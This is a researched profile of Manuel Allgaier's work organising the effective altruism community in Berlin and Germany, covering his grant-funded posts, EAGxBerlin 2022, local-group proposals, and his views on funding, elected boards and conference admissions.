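# Manuel Allgaier's work and views on building the effective altruism and AI safety communities in Germany

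## Allgaier's career and his national role in German effective altruism

Manuel Allgaier is a German community organiser in the effective altruism movement. He ran the movement's Berlin group from 2019 to 2021, held the title of director of EA Germany in 2021 and 2022, and led the conference EAGxBerlin in September 2022. He now works on AI Safety Berlin, a network of people in the city who work on AI safety research, policy and field-building. Field-building means bringing more people into a field, improving their skills and connecting them with each other.

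Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Community building means bringing people into the movement, connecting them and helping them act, through groups, events and advice. A local group gives newcomers someone to ask and members company, and it may steer people towards more useful careers or larger donations. Allgaier and six other German organisers described these functions in July 2019 in *Announcing plans for a German Effective Altruism Network focused on Community Building*. They also wrote that the usual weakness of such groups is that the students or professionals who run them are often still learning what effective altruism is. One remedy is to pay someone to organise full-time, and in the spring of 2020 Allgaier was the only person in Germany with such a post.

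### Career

Allgaier writes on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, that he studied environmental science, economics and IT, and worked in sustainability consulting and charity management before he turned to organising. He has lived in Phnom Penh, Amsterdam and Berlin. In 2019 he helped found the Netzwerk für Effektiven Altruismus Deutschland (NEAD), a volunteer association. His short biography in NEAD's *Announcing the launch of the German Effective Altruism Network*, from late that year, also mentions time in education and says effective altruism made him rethink his career plans.

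Allgaier began working full-time for the movement in 2019 with a grant from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), an international organisation that funds and supports many EA groups and conferences. CEA funded his Berlin post and then his national one. His last paid job of this kind was working on EAGxBerlin 2022. Regional organisers run EAGx conferences with CEA's support, and the admission bar is lower than for the main EA Global conferences. He then took a career break, partly to explore AI safety and "longtermist" ideas, which give great weight to the far future. A more recent profile of his lists AI Safety Berlin and "a matching tool" as his current work.

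NEAD's publications from 2019 and 2020 confirm the Berlin grant. The dates of the national post come from Allgaier himself and should be read with some caution, because several organizations could claim to represent effective altruism in Germany at the time.

### Who organised effective altruism in Germany

Until late 2018 the Effective Altruism Foundation supported and coordinated the German groups. It then withdrew to concentrate mainly on research, according to NEAD, whose founders wanted to fill the gap. (The foundation's German association, the Stiftung für Effektiven Altruismus, describes itself as no longer active as of 2025.)

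The seven organisers of July 2019 thought German groups lacked practical support. CEA could fund a group, but only by sending money to somebody's private bank account, which involved a good deal of overhead, and it was too far away to know how each group handled its finances or replaced a departing leader. An association could have one bank account and one website for everybody, hold retreats, and bring together organisers from different cities who wanted to work on the same thing, such as career workshops. The seven also thought the movement could grow. Its 2018 survey had counted 185 engaged people in Germany, about two per million inhabitants. Using Britain and Norway as a guide, they estimated that about six per million was plausible, or some 370 more people. This rough extrapolation assumes that Germans would take to the movement as readily as the British and Norwegians had.

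Organisers founded NEAD on 5 October 2019 at a retreat in Cologne and presented a team of nine, including Allgaier. Anyone who shared the movement's principles could join after two short conversations with experienced members, but only "coordinators", who committed to specific work, could vote in the general assembly. NEAD's plans included one-to-one matching of members across the country, with career coaching, and tailored support for local groups.

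In January 2020 CEA turned down the association's application for a grant to do this professionally, and NEAD rethought its structure and relaunched in June. In the meantime two of its volunteers interviewed the coordinators of every local group they knew of. Ilin, Oelfke and Jehn published the results in August 2020. Germany had 25 active groups, most with five to ten active members, so about 150 active people and perhaps 300 members in all. Six groups doubted that they would last much longer, usually because their most active people had left for jobs. The groups most often asked for contact with one another and some overall structure. Only about half reported any contact with CEA or NEAD.

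A separate organisation, Effektiv Spenden, handled donations. In *Effektiv Spenden*, Schwiecker (2020) describes it as a platform, founded in early 2019 in close coordination with the Effective Altruism Foundation, that passes German donations on to selected charities. It also ran effektiveraltruismus.de, the website that Germans curious about effective altruism were most likely to find. By 2020, the German community included 25 volunteer groups, a volunteer association without a grant, Effektiv Spenden, and Allgaier, whose salary came from abroad.

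### The grant behind the job

A Community Building Grant pays a person to organise a city or national EA group. The grant can go to an individual, which is how one organiser could hold a national post while the national association received no grant. In its review of 2020, CEA reported that the programme cost $1.32 million and resulted in the equivalent of 20 full-time organisers across 20 groups. For 2021, CEA set a baseline budget of $1.29 million and wanted the equivalent of five more full-time organisers in its priority groups.

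CEA tried to find out what the money achieved by surveying 145 people from groups that had received ten major grants in 2019. It judged that 86 of them had taken significant action based on a good understanding of EA ideas. For each of the 86, it then rated how much difference it believed the group had made compared with what the person would have done anyway, which people in the movement call "counterfactual impact". CEA rated this impact weak in 64 cases, moderate in 19 and strong in 3.

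In one anonymised example of a strong case, a gifted technical graduate had gone to more than 20 group events in a year, made friends at a retreat, moved on to technical workshops and career coaching, and become a researcher at a longtermist organisation. In a weak case, someone had chosen their current job on EA principles, had pledged to donate, and thought they would not have considered that job without the group. CEA relied on members' own reports and its judgement of their answers, and fewer people filled in the survey than it had hoped. The totals also pool ten grants, so they can't be used to judge Berlin or Allgaier, but they indicate that a funder could expect a typical grant to produce many small nudges and, rarely, a changed career. CEA nevertheless raised its bar for new grants in 2020.

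### What "director of EA Germany" meant

Allgaier's post was narrower than his title, which suggests the head of an organisation with a board and staff. In its strategy for 2023, EA Germany says that one person on a national Community Building Grant worked independently of the association from 2020 to 2022. The strategy does not name this person, but it is almost certainly Allgaier, who was the only paid community builder in the country in 2020 and who says that CEA funded his national post.

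The dates do not quite agree, since he gives 2021–22 for the directorship. He may have started national work before he held the title. In mid-2020 Ilin and colleagues described him as "mostly responsible" for Berlin, which leaves room for work beyond the city, but this explanation is a guess.

Readers who see Allgaier's title today are also likely to mistake him for a former head of NEAD, because that association only took the name Effektiver Altruismus Deutschland (EA Germany) in 2022. NEAD had its own volunteer board and programme throughout his time in the post. His title did not put him in charge of the local groups, which volunteers ran, or of the national website.

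NEAD's recap of January 2021 gives the clearest account of his national work. It listed career coaching, one-to-one matching of people who should meet, calls for community builders, a directory of organisers, and support for groups. This fits the interests he stated in 2019, which were retreats, career conversations and "networking systems". It also addresses the complaint in the 2020 interviews fairly directly, because a directory and a regular call are easy ways to put isolated organisers in touch. But NEAD's own plans had included matching, career coaching and group support a year earlier, so two bodies now had a claim to the same tasks, though only one had a paid position.

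Allgaier later put the community he served at about 500 active people, compared with the 150 given in the 2020 interviews and the association's 2023 figure of about 300. The three counts probably use "active" differently, and none has a definition strict enough to choose between them.

### The engaged few and the wider audience

NEAD and Allgaier divided the work partly by audience. Organisers often picture a community as a funnel, or as CEA's concentric circles, which run from an outer audience through followers, participants and contributors to a small core. Each step inward requires more of people, and fewer take it. *EA Germany's 2024 report, 2025 strategy and funding* (Tegeler and Gruban, 2024) shows how the numbers fell in a later year. The newsletter had more than 3,800 subscribers, each round of the introductory course drew 40 to 45 applications, and 22 people completed the summer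 round.

Allgaier concentrated on the most engaged people. Career coaching takes an hour or more per person and helps only if the person is ready to act, and help for an organiser reaches others only through that organiser. NEAD addressed a broader audience because its interviews showed that people drifted away when their group dissolved, when there was no group nearby, when the group focused only on topics they didn't care about, or when they didn't feel represented by its members. Ilin and colleagues estimated that between 10 and 100 motivated people lived outside any group and would benefit from a national network in the short term. They wanted a person's chance of staying in the movement to depend less on where that person lived. They also expected the mostly student membership to move into jobs within a few years, the point at which groups had been losing their best people.

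The opposing argument is that a few people account for most of the good a community does. In its report on 2023, EA Germany applied this view to careers and expected most of its impact to come from a few individuals. CEA's 3 strong cases out of 86 also suggest this. If that is right, an hour with someone about to change career is worth more than an hour on a newsletter. But the community has to attract and keep those few people before anyone can coach them, and a future researcher might leave two years too early because the group in her town closed. CEA looked for recruits where they were easiest to find and, in its strategy as of 2021, put particular emphasis on university groups, which were of limited use to someone with a job in a town without one.

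Allgaier promised a strategy update for March 2021. No public copy of it is known, nor is any review of his directorship by him, CEA or the association. It is therefore unknown how he weighed the five tasks against each other, or how many people he coached or matched as national director.

### The association takes over

The association took on more work towards the end of his term. In late 2021 it began to act as "employer of record" for people with grants, formally employing them and handling payroll and tax while a funder paid. It also began to hold and administer money for local groups without a legal form of their own, and hired a part-time operations associate on a Community Building Grant. In May 2022 members elected a new board, which decided to apply to CEA for three more posts, two co-directors and a project manager. Sarah Tegeler and Patrick Gruban started as co-directors in September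 and November. The renamed association took over the website from Effektiv Spenden. CEA-funded national organising now took place inside the association, under its board.

The new directors asked more than 60 people what they expected of a national organisation, and gathered another 133 wishes at a session during EAGxBerlin. People regularly asked for a central, professional point of contact. EA Germany listed a "history of double structures" among its weaknesses, because the foundation, the grants and the association had existed side by side and caused confusion. It also complained of chaotic communication across too many tools and mailing lists. These criticisms concern an arrangement of which Allgaier was only one part. The foundation had already withdrawn when CEA chose to pay an individual and turned down the association.

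Tegeler and Gruban were less sure that a tidier structure would do much good. They cited an unpublished document by a co-founder of the Effective Altruism Foundation, titled "EA national groups are a solution in search of a problem". They granted that a national group's impact is sometimes easy to identify, as when someone donates to effective charities they would never have heard of without the group's media work. Its impact on a career change is harder to identify, because the change may take years and many contacts, and a national body that only helps local organisers influences it even less directly.

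They borrowed a method from marketing, multi-touch attribution, in which people who have made a large change say how much of it they owe to each contact along the way. The value of a programme is then roughly

n × (1 − d) × w × v

where n is the number of people it reaches, d the share who drop out before they change anything, w the weight they give the programme in their decision, and v the expected good that each of them does as a result of the change. Suppose a retreat has 20 guests, three quarters of them never act, the others credit it with a tenth of their decision, and each such decision is worth €10,000 in donations. The retreat is then worth 20 × 0.25 × 0.1 × €10,000, or €5,000. The arithmetic is simple and the inputs are not. Tegeler and Gruban expected the self-reported weights to be biased, had no good way to price a career change, and feared that the method would miss people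 who acted on their own. Similar difficulties would have met anyone who tried to evaluate Allgaier's coaching and matching.

Simple head counts are available, though they were made in different ways:

| Time | Local groups | Regularly active people | Paid national capacity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2020 | 25 | about 150 | one organiser, mostly for Berlin | Ilin and colleagues |
| End of 2022 | 25 | no count | two co-directors, one part-time associate | EA Germany |
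| 2023 | 27 | more than 300 | 4 full-time equivalents | EA Germany |
| 2024 | 29 | more than 300 | 2.7 full-time equivalents | Tegeler and Gruban |

The number of groups was the same at the end of Allgaier's time in the national role as before it. Six of the 25 groups had feared for their survival in 2020, and a pandemic followed, so keeping the number steady may have been an achievement, but it may equally have had little to do with him. The number of active people rose, but we can't tell whether this happened during his term or his successors' first year, because nobody published a count in between.

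The expansion was short. CEA cut its grant to the association by 40 per cent for 2024, and private donations closed the gap. Core spending that year was about €360,000. The association also tried to move into AI safety field-building in 2024 but did not find a project that the team thought it was well placed to run. Gruban left after two years.

EA Germany (2025) announced in its strategy for that year that it would put less effort into a large community and more into a smaller, highly committed network. It would admit only volunteers and participants who showed some commitment, whereas its bar had previously been "very low", and would follow up with promising people more often. After holding 77 short advisory conversations in 2024, it had concluded that it could not help people who had not taken a first step, begun to plan a career, or brought a clear question. It planned to turn such applicants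 away with written suggestions.

This is close to the end of the funnel where Allgaier had worked in 2021, though the association did not present the change as a return to his approach and gave different reasons for it. Applications to its programmes had fallen, attendance at the monthly organisers' call had slipped from about 15 to under 10, and the last organisers' retreat had drawn 16 people. CEA also offered much of the same support internationally. The association therefore handed the regular check-ins with local groups and the organisers' retreats over to CEA, and planned to replace the German call with a European one. A reader of the strategy objected that CEA's mentoring scheme for organisers was for university groups. EA Germany agreed that the scheme focused on them, but pointed out that most German groups mix students with other residents, and promised individual calls to any group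 the scheme did not cover.

The strategy still listed the role of national groups as an open question. While drafting the 2023 strategy in November 2022, Tegeler and Gruban had observed that many national organisations mainly serve the capital or a few nearby places, whereas their own team and organisers were spread across the country. Tegeler advertised for a new director in April 2026, in a comment on Valerie's *EA Organisation Updates thread* (2026). Her successor is Niels Doehring, a former neuroscientist who had organised EAGxBerlin 2025 and recently moved to Berlin. In the invitation to a talk on his plans, Doehring and fellow organiser Milli wrote that the new focus would include more in-person events in Berlin.

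## Organising the Berlin group, the unconference and EAGxBerlin 2022

Allgaier organised EA Berlin before he took on a national role. Unlike most German groups, EA Berlin is not centred on a university. Its members are students and professionals, and many of the professionals have jobs unrelated to effective altruism.

The accounts of the group's ordinary evenings date from 2022 and later, when Allgaier no longer held the Berlin job, though he still posted invitations and gave advice. These accounts show how a city group works, but they are weaker evidence of how he ran this one during the pandemic.

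### How the city group works

EA Berlin usually holds at least one evening event a week and occasionally a larger gathering, according to *Effective Altruism Berlin*. Volunteers do all the work because funding for a new paid organiser did not come through in 2023. Many members also arrange private get-togethers, which newcomers tend to hear about only after attending a public event.

The monthly meetup is one of the easiest ways into the Berlin group. For the February 2023 meetup, the host, Seehrich, asked people to arrive at eight. Announcements and "speed meetings", short conversations between people who may not know each other, began at ten past, and from half past eight the guests talked about whatever they liked. They could skip the speed meetings or drop in for ten minutes. Seehrich offered to introduce newcomers to the others, but warned that there would be no time for a full introduction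 to effective altruism and gave them websites to read beforehand. Fifteen people said they would come and sixteen said they might. For a later meetup, the EA Berlin team replaced the speed meetings with a quarter-hour introduction for newcomers.

Other volunteers run a monthly discussion evening. Luz Q, David N and Isajoy (2024) explain in *Food for Thought event series* that they hold it in a public venue, or in a park in summer, and let anyone drop in, so that people new to the movement can try it with little commitment.

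Allgaier's forum profile does not reliably show who did what, because it also lists the February meetup, which Seehrich posted and hosted, and several events that another organiser, Milli, posted. Allgaier's own posts from 2022 include a talk on alternative proteins and EU policy and a series of monthly meetups, some at Aurea, a new space for people interested in longtermism.

During the day, the community's professionals gather at Teamwork, a coworking space in Wedding, in the north-west of the city. The donation platform Effektiv Spenden runs the space, and EA Berlin borrows it for events. The regulars have lunch together every day. Visitors from abroad also come, so a newcomer can meet people from several organisations without arranging anything.

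MartinBerlin, Werdermann and Milli (2023) give the best figures for the community's size in *An EA's guide to Berlin*. They published it in November 2023, about two years after Allgaier's Berlin job ended, and thanked him as one of several contributors.

| Level of engagement | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Generally interested | 200–260 | 60–80 per cent of the members of the group's Telegram chat |
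| Engaged enough for admission to an EAGx | about 160 | people accepted to EAGxBerlin 2023 who named Berlin as their nearest city |
| Working at an EA organisation, or similarly engaged | 50–60 | about 50 members of Teamwork, plus others who rarely go there |
| Organising events every month | about 10 | volunteers |

The figure of 160 leaves out anyone who did not apply to that conference and includes some people from outside the city. In a 2023 comment, Allgaier called Berlin the seventh-largest city group in the movement, with "100s of engaged members", which fits the table only if fairly casual members count as engaged. Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for 2019 or 2021, so we cannot tell from the table whether the group grew while he ran it.

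### The unconference of August 2020

Organisers had planned an EAGxBerlin for 2020 but held it online instead, as EAGxVirtual, on 13 and 14 June. A week later the same team held an online day for people who had not yet had a chance to present their ideas. The team supplied the timetable and technical help and asked participants to provide the content, according to *EAGxVirtual Unconference Saturday June 20th 2020* (2020).

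Allgaier and Carolin Basilowski organised the European EA Unconference in August 2020. Its 50 participants gave it an average rating of 9.4 out of 10. Participants propose and run the sessions at an unconference, so a student may lead a workshop that a senior researcher attends.

A community builder who first met the movement in person at a 2020 unconference, probably this one, later wrote that the career articles had led them to expect something elitist, but that they found people warm and caring. They added that they might not have stayed if their first contact had been one of the "fancy professional events". Another regular participant found the German unconferences more useful for networking than the official conferences, which felt forced and formal, but admitted this might be personal taste. Both were enthusiasts commenting on a post they liked, but they identify something a conventional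 conference can easily lack, enough unhurried time for strangers to become friends.

The German unconferences later moved away from professional topics and became a summer camp that volunteers run and participants pay for. The movement no longer sponsors it. In 2026 Allgaier called the previous year's summer camp, apparently the same one, "one of my highlights", and mentioned seeing old friends again and making new ones he had kept in touch with.

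After the conference, he returned to smaller events, co-leading a retreat in January 2023 for people from eastern Germany at Wannsee, on the edge of Berlin. *East German EA Retreat* lists him as responsible for content and admissions, and Isidor Regenfuß for the venue and logistics. It was one of three regional retreats that month, which had 155 participants in total.

### EAGxBerlin 2022

The Stiftung für Effektiven Altruismus expected about 300 people at the last EAGx in Berlin before the pandemic, a two-day event at the Technical University (*Effective Altruism Global X Berlin 2017*, 2017). After the 2020 edition went online, organisers hoped to hold one in 2021, but the conference did not return until 2022, five years after the 2017 event.

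EAGxBerlin 2022 took place from 16 to 18 September at the Urania, a venue for science events, with Allgaier as event lead. The first announcement gave a size of 500 to 1,000 people, and a later version raised the lower figure to 700. The programme began on Friday evening with a reception and a career fair, and ran from 10 am to 10 pm on Saturday and Sunday. Besides talks and workshops, the organisers set aside plenty of time for one-to-one conversations and helped match participants with recruiters, funders, advisers and possible collaborators. The event was held in person and in English.

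Members of the local group arranged coworking and meetups in the days before the event and the week after it, and Allgaier posted an invitation to an afternoon meetup for early arrivals. The organisers advised guests to take the following Monday off to recover and see more of the people they had met.

Allgaier and EA Berlin both report that about 900 people came. That was three times the number expected in 2017, and Allgaier compared it to attendance at the main EA Global conference in London before the pandemic. Berlin has since held the conference every year, but organisers have recently planned for fewer people. *EAGxBerlin 2025* (2025) describes the event, with more than 500 registrations, as already "on track to be the biggest EAGx Berlin in recent years". *EAGxBerlin 2026* (2026) gives an expected attendance of more than 600.

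Participants rated the 2022 conference 8.7 out of 10, according to Allgaier. He read all of their feedback and later publicly described one of the more controversial sessions, a talk on investing by a co-founder of SageWealth, a Berlin company that sells investment portfolios. Some participants, especially those new to the subject, found the talk quite helpful, while others, including some who knew more about investing, were critical.

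The argument continued on the EA Forum when the company presented its product there. Allgaier wrote that he liked the founders and agreed that many people in the movement leave too much money idle in bank accounts. But he thought conferences and the forum were probably the wrong places to advertise such products, unless the seller also gave the reasons not to buy and the alternatives from other companies. Patrick Gruban, writing in a personal capacity, thought it had been wrong to give the company a stage at three of the movement's conferences, because cheaper products of the same kind were available and the founders were mixing their plans to donate with a sales pitch. The company answered that 95 per cent of the talk had been educational, that it had applied and been accepted like anyone else, and that there were no guidelines for businesses.

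The last point is fair, because an organiser who wants to keep salesmanship out of a programme needs a rule before speakers apply, and Allgaier stated his view only after the event. The episode also shows a weakness of audience ratings, since the beginners who liked the talk were the least able to judge whether the product was good value.

### What the ratings can and cannot show

An 8.7 sounds excellent until one sees what other events score. Tegeler and Gruban (2023), in *EA Germany’s Mid-Year Update 2023*, give ratings for five German events or groups of events between January and August 2023. Here are some of them beside Allgaier's:

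| Event | Participants | Rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| European EA Unconference, August 2020 | 50 | 9.4 |
| EAGxBerlin, September 2022 | about 900 | 8.7 |
| Three regional retreats, January 2023 | 155 | 8.8–8.9 |
| Retreat for local organisers, March 2023 | 27 | 9.2 |
| Career programme, May and June 2023 | 21 | 8.1 |

These scores come from different questions, so small differences between them mean little. Almost all fall between 8 and 9.5, as one would expect from people who chose to apply and spent a weekend with others who share their interests. Small residential events also tend to score slightly higher than large conferences, so the gap between Allgaier's two events may be due more to their format than to anything he did better in 2020. EAGxBerkeley, a conference in California with 600 registrations, took place three months after EAGxBerlin and scored 8.5.

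Organisers commonly ask participants how likely they are to recommend an event. For CEA, SEADS analysed survey answers to this question from the movement's conferences between 2016 and 2020, and found that people who rated the community-related activities highly were also more likely to recommend the event. SEADS cautioned that this was only a correlation; someone in a good mood may rate everything highly.

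Even a perfect measure of enjoyment would not show whether a conference changed what people did afterwards. Two conferences with 900 attendees each could both score 8.7 even if everyone at the first went back to what they were doing, while five people at the second met an employer and spent the next decade on work they would not otherwise have found. A survey at the end of the conference cannot distinguish the two, because changes in careers or donations have not happened yet. An organiser would have to ask again a year or more later, and also ask what people would have done without the conference.

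CEA's events staff accept much of this. When a critic objected that they counted new connections between participants rather than the results of those connections, Ollie from the events team basically agreed. He called connections a decent, measurable proxy and described the figures as an interim report on immediate outcomes.

Two months after the organisers' retreat of March 2023, Tegeler and Gruban surveyed the 27 participants again, and 14 replied. One had begun to help run the national introductory course, a local group had changed its curriculum, and someone felt inspired to donate more. These changes are small, and people with something to report were probably more likely to reply, but the survey did find some changes in what people did.

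No comparable follow-up of EAGxBerlin 2022 appears to be public. One attendee, Milli, dates his involvement in effective altruism to that conference. In *An EA's guide to Berlin*, a year later, he introduces himself as an organiser of EA Berlin and a freelance software engineer who donates. A volunteer who organises events for years is a substantial result for one weekend, but he might have found the group some other way, and one case out of 900 doesn't show how often this happened.

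### "Actually local groups"

In March 2025 Allgaier proposed "actually local groups" for people who live within ten minutes of one another. He argued that group members in cities like Berlin and London often travel 30 to 45 minutes or more to meet, which people will do for an evening event but not for lunch or a short walk. The Berlin guide gives a similar figure, 40 minutes, for many journeys across the city.

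As a first step, he asked Berlin members to make their locations on the EA Forum's map more precise. Most had entered only "Berlin", so the map placed them all in the city centre. He suggested giving a postcode or a nearby landmark, such as an underground station, accurate to about 300 metres, but not a full address. He also asked them to add a photograph and a line or two about their interests, and to encourage others to do the same.

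Allgaier advised anyone organising a first lunch to choose a date, time and place and ask at least five people, or to agree on a date with one person and then invite everybody else. At worst, he wrote, people would decline or not reply. He offered to help organise lunches at about one o'clock in Wedding if enough people were interested.

He also hoped that members of the group would live near each other. Several shared flats had already formed around Teamwork in Wedding, and he saw room for a second cluster in Friedrichshain, Kreuzberg and Neukölln, and perhaps another in Prenzlauer Berg. Each cluster could have its own chat group for coworking, events and finding flats. For more ambitious readers, he linked to an account by a woman in New York who had got 22 friends to live within walking distance of her.

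The EA Berlin University Group is a useful test of his reasoning. After two years, its organisers expected to wind it down unless successors came forward. Meetings typically drew three to six people, two or three of them organisers. Perhaps 5 to 7 per cent of the students who took a flyer at university fairs turned up. One organiser blamed distance, among other things, because students live all over Berlin and those who go home after class have to travel 30 to 60 minutes to come back in the evening.

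So far this supports Allgaier, but the group tried three campuses with no visible effect on attendance. Its organiser put at least as much weight on the lack of a core of people who already enjoyed meeting. A newcomer who found three others in a classroom, most of them organisers, concluded that the group was failing and did not return. Neighbourhood groups could make this worse, because they divide a small community into smaller ones. If the roughly 160 people in the guide's second row were spread evenly over Berlin's twelve boroughs, each borough would have about 13. If one in five were free for lunch on a given day, two or three would come.

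Allgaier's plan addresses this in two ways. A café lunch can succeed with far fewer people than a classroom meeting, where a turnout of three looks like a failure. A shared flat also supplies a core of people who already know each other. But such flats were concentrated around Teamwork, so the plan looks most likely to work in the part of the city that needs it least, since people there already had lunch together every day.

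The two accounts agree on how to start. The university organiser had spent weeks asking members of a chat group which book they wanted to read and when, received few answers, and later thought it would have been better to contact the keenest people directly and begin. Allgaier's advice to fix a date and invite people avoids this problem. He repeated the general point in 2026, writing that people should "be the change they want to see" more often in community building.

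There is little evidence that anyone took up the proposal. The post was popular, with 100 points on the forum, but drew only four comments. One reader, apparently in Britain, had updated a location on the map, and another recommended an online group for people with no fellow members nearby. No commenter reported that a lunch took place, and no account of a neighbourhood group in Berlin has turned up since, although such small gatherings would be unlikely to leave a public record.

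City-wide events have continued to draw people. In March 2026 Allgaier posted an invitation to a two-to-three-hour walk through the Grunewald, a forest on the western edge of Berlin, and up the Teufelsberg, a 120-metre hill. According to EA Berlin's *Peak Impact (Grunewald Hike)*, 43 people went. Most of them must have travelled a long way, which is more worthwhile for an afternoon's walk than for a lunch.

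## His views on funding, governance and admissions

Allgaier has given his views on how to run a community mostly in short comments on other people's posts. Many of these comments date from 2023 and 2026, after he had left paid organising. He often states how confident he is, and sometimes concedes much of the opposing argument.

### Depending on one funder

CEA approved every funding application Allgaier made between 2019 and 2022. He is grateful for this, but in 2026 he wrote that he had sometimes found it hard that an organisation serving about 500 active people depended on one foundation, whose constraints might differ from EA Germany's. He thought that Rob Gledhill, who managed CEA's community building grants at the time, had handled this dilemma very well. But he also thought that even a great grantmaker could not make up for a lack of other funders.

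A failed attempt to hire his successor in Berlin had already pushed him towards this view. Tegeler and Gruban reported in September 2023 that EA Germany had run a hiring round for a Berlin community builder and then cancelled it for lack of funding. Allgaier and CEA disagree about what happened.

In mid-2023 Allgaier wrote that CEA had committed the money and then withdrawn it, which left the top candidates unexpectedly without funding. He had heard that this was mainly because city groups had become a lower priority after reports of sexual harassment in the movement. *Effective Altruism Has a Sexual Harassment Problem, Women Say* (Alter, 2023), published that February, described the experiences of seven women connected to effective altruism. Allgaier understood why funders hesitated, but as far as he knew none of the cases had happened in Germany. He added that CEA might have had other reasons,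 and that the decision had not affected him personally.

Rothman, of CEA's groups team, replied that CEA had never promised the money. When EA Germany approached it in the autumn of 2022, CEA had welcomed a hiring round but warned that funding was not guaranteed and that the bar for another full-time post in Germany would be high. In November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, along with a fund that had granted more than $40 million to movement building that year. CEA then told EA Germany that its chances of getting funding had fallen. It eventually judged that the money might do more good in a new country or region than on another salary in Germany. Rothman denied that the harassment reports had influenced the decision.

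Rothman's account of whether CEA made a commitment deserves more weight than Allgaier's, because CEA took part in the talks and Allgaier had left paid work by then. Rothman also gave a sequence of events that EA Germany could easily have disputed. CEA's motives are harder to establish from outside, and somebody evidently explained them differently to Allgaier.

His conclusion holds either way. EA Germany put candidates through a hiring round for a post with one likely funder, and lost the post when that funder declined. Rothman agreed that groups should think about diversifying their funding.

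Allgaier also conceded that it is fair for funders to give groups less when total funding shrinks, and that there are strong arguments for favouring groups focused on a cause or career over broad EA groups. He still thought it a poor outcome that one of the movement's largest city groups could not get funding for even a part-time post. The best objection, made in Rothman's reply, is that a funder has to consider what the next salary would add. It may add less in a city as large as Berlin, where many capable volunteers can keep the group going, than in a country where a group may never start without a paid organiser.

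Diversifying is also difficult. By mid-2023, probably fewer than ten EA groups had ever received money from private donors. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, had long supplied most of CEA's budget, and in 2022 it provided more than four fifths of the money for the EA Infrastructure Fund, the other obvious place for a city group to apply. If a group gets half its budget from each of two funders, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of withdrawing in a given year, the group has a 4 per cent chance of losing everything, compared with 20 per cent with one funder. Its chance of losing at least half rises to 36 per cent. If both funders rely on the same foundation and cut funding at the same time, the second gives hardly any protection.

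Swapping one funder for another doesn't help either. *The reality of long term EA community building*, by EA Barcelona's two organisers, recounts how the Infrastructure Fund paid for up to 1.2 full-time posts at the group from May 2023 until December 2025, then unexpectedly decided not to continue. CEA has since announced, in *Transitioning the Community Building Grants Program*, that EA Funds, which runs the Infrastructure Fund, will take over evaluating its community building grants. Funding for the groups continues, but they will have fewer separate evaluators to approach.

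EA Germany looked for other money after the Berlin case. In its report on 2023, it listed grants from CEA and an Open Philanthropy programme, and asked donors for another €37,000. Allgaier thought that members could pay most of the cost of coworking and shared living spaces, so that these would not depend on donors. He also liked Manifund, a crowdfunding platform, because it made small-scale fundraising easier. In 2026, after people on the EA Forum objected to a hire at Manifund, he regretted that many charities and donors in the movement could practically no longer use it.

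### Elected boards

Many national EA organisations with paid staff, including those in France, Norway and Germany, are associations whose members elect the board every year or two. Allgaier defended this model in a comment on the discussion site LessWrong, arguing that members can remove a board that serves them badly. He acknowledged that the average member often knows too little to judge a board member's performance, and that elections sometimes favour charm over competence. He still thought it was the best option for national EA organisations, with "medium confidence". He was less sure about other charities, and asked which of them had clearly defined members, such as beneficiaries, who could vote.

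In September 2023 EA Germany had only 108 voting members, so well over half of the 300 or more regulars in the local groups had no vote. Many of them could probably have joined, since membership is free and requires only an interview and some engagement. These requirements should make voters better informed, but also more likely to know the board personally.

A reader of NEAD's January 2021 recap thought such closeness made oversight harder. People rarely criticise their leaders, the reader argued, because doing so takes effort and is emotionally difficult, and it gets harder the closer they are to the person they oversee. At least twice, the reader and others in local groups had avoided raising behaviour they thought was far from ideal because they were friendly with the person concerned. The reader also cited Amnesty International, where members have democratic oversight but, by the reader's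 account, workplace bullying came to light only after a suicide. The reader thought that publishing its reasoning and asking for feedback might be enough for a small new organisation.

Appointed boards are made up of friends too, so the objection applies to more than elections. A secret ballot even has an advantage, because members can vote against a friend without confronting them. But members who never hear of a problem will re-elect the people responsible for it, so the ignorance Allgaier concedes is more serious than he suggests. An elected board therefore needs a safe way for complaints to reach the voters, or at least the other board members. Allgaier's forum profile has included a link for anonymous feedback on him and his work, which is an easy step in that direction.

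A member of EA Germany's team wrote that oversight by members encourages transparency and engagement but probably does not change much of what the team does. The power to dismiss a board may matter only when things go badly. Allgaier's national post seems to have lacked this safeguard because it was outside the association.

### Who gets into a conference

According to *What are EA Global and EAGx Events?*, CEA decides who may attend EA Global, while local organisers handle admissions to EAGx conferences. As an EAGx organiser in 2022, Allgaier therefore helped decide who could attend. He has also consoled people CEA had rejected, advising one to try a nearby EAGx, which in his experience is about as valuable for most people.

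In 2026 he argued that "organizers should invite who they want" is an acceptable norm for private events but not for major community ones. At events under the EA name, he had tried to do what was best for the participants and the community, and had admitted people he disliked or felt unsure about. Rejecting them would have "felt off" unless other organisers had at least reviewed the decision and, whenever possible, someone had heard the applicant's side. He objected that organisers make many such decisions confidentially, and that the person affected often never learns why.

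Whether organisers owe applicants this much depends on whether the event belongs to the organisers or the community. In an earlier forum debate, one commenter argued that CEA's power to run its conferences does not come from the community, so it has considerable room to do what it thinks best. Another replied that EA Global, the movement's central gathering, is one of its most obvious community institutions. In *How CEA approaches applications to our programs*, Labenz (2022) wrote that CEA's programmes exist to have a positive impact on the world, and that serving the community is not an end in itself. On this view, even a very committed applicant has no claim to a place. Labenz accepted that CEA's judgements are subjective and sometimes mistaken, but CEA still gives little individual feedback.

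CEA's events staff have also said they worry that giving detailed reasons for rejections would help people game the process, and they have maintained a policy of not discussing individual applications in public. A critic found the policy hard to justify when the applicant had agreed to a public discussion. CEA accepted 84 per cent of applicants to EA Global in 2024. With such a high acceptance rate, rejected applicants are more likely to take the decision personally, but staff also have fewer rejections to explain.

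Confidentiality matters much more when the doubt is about someone's conduct. Suppose a woman reports that a man harassed her at a retreat, and he applies to the next conference. If the organisers tell him what the complaint is, he may work out who made it, and others may then hesitate to come forward. If they tell him nothing, he can't correct a mistake, even if they have the wrong person. Allgaier's "whenever possible" leaves room for such cases, but he gives no rule for deciding when it is possible. His other requirement is easier to meet, since a second organiser can review the file under the same promise of confidentiality. A second review protects against one person's dislike, but less well against a prejudice the whole team shares.

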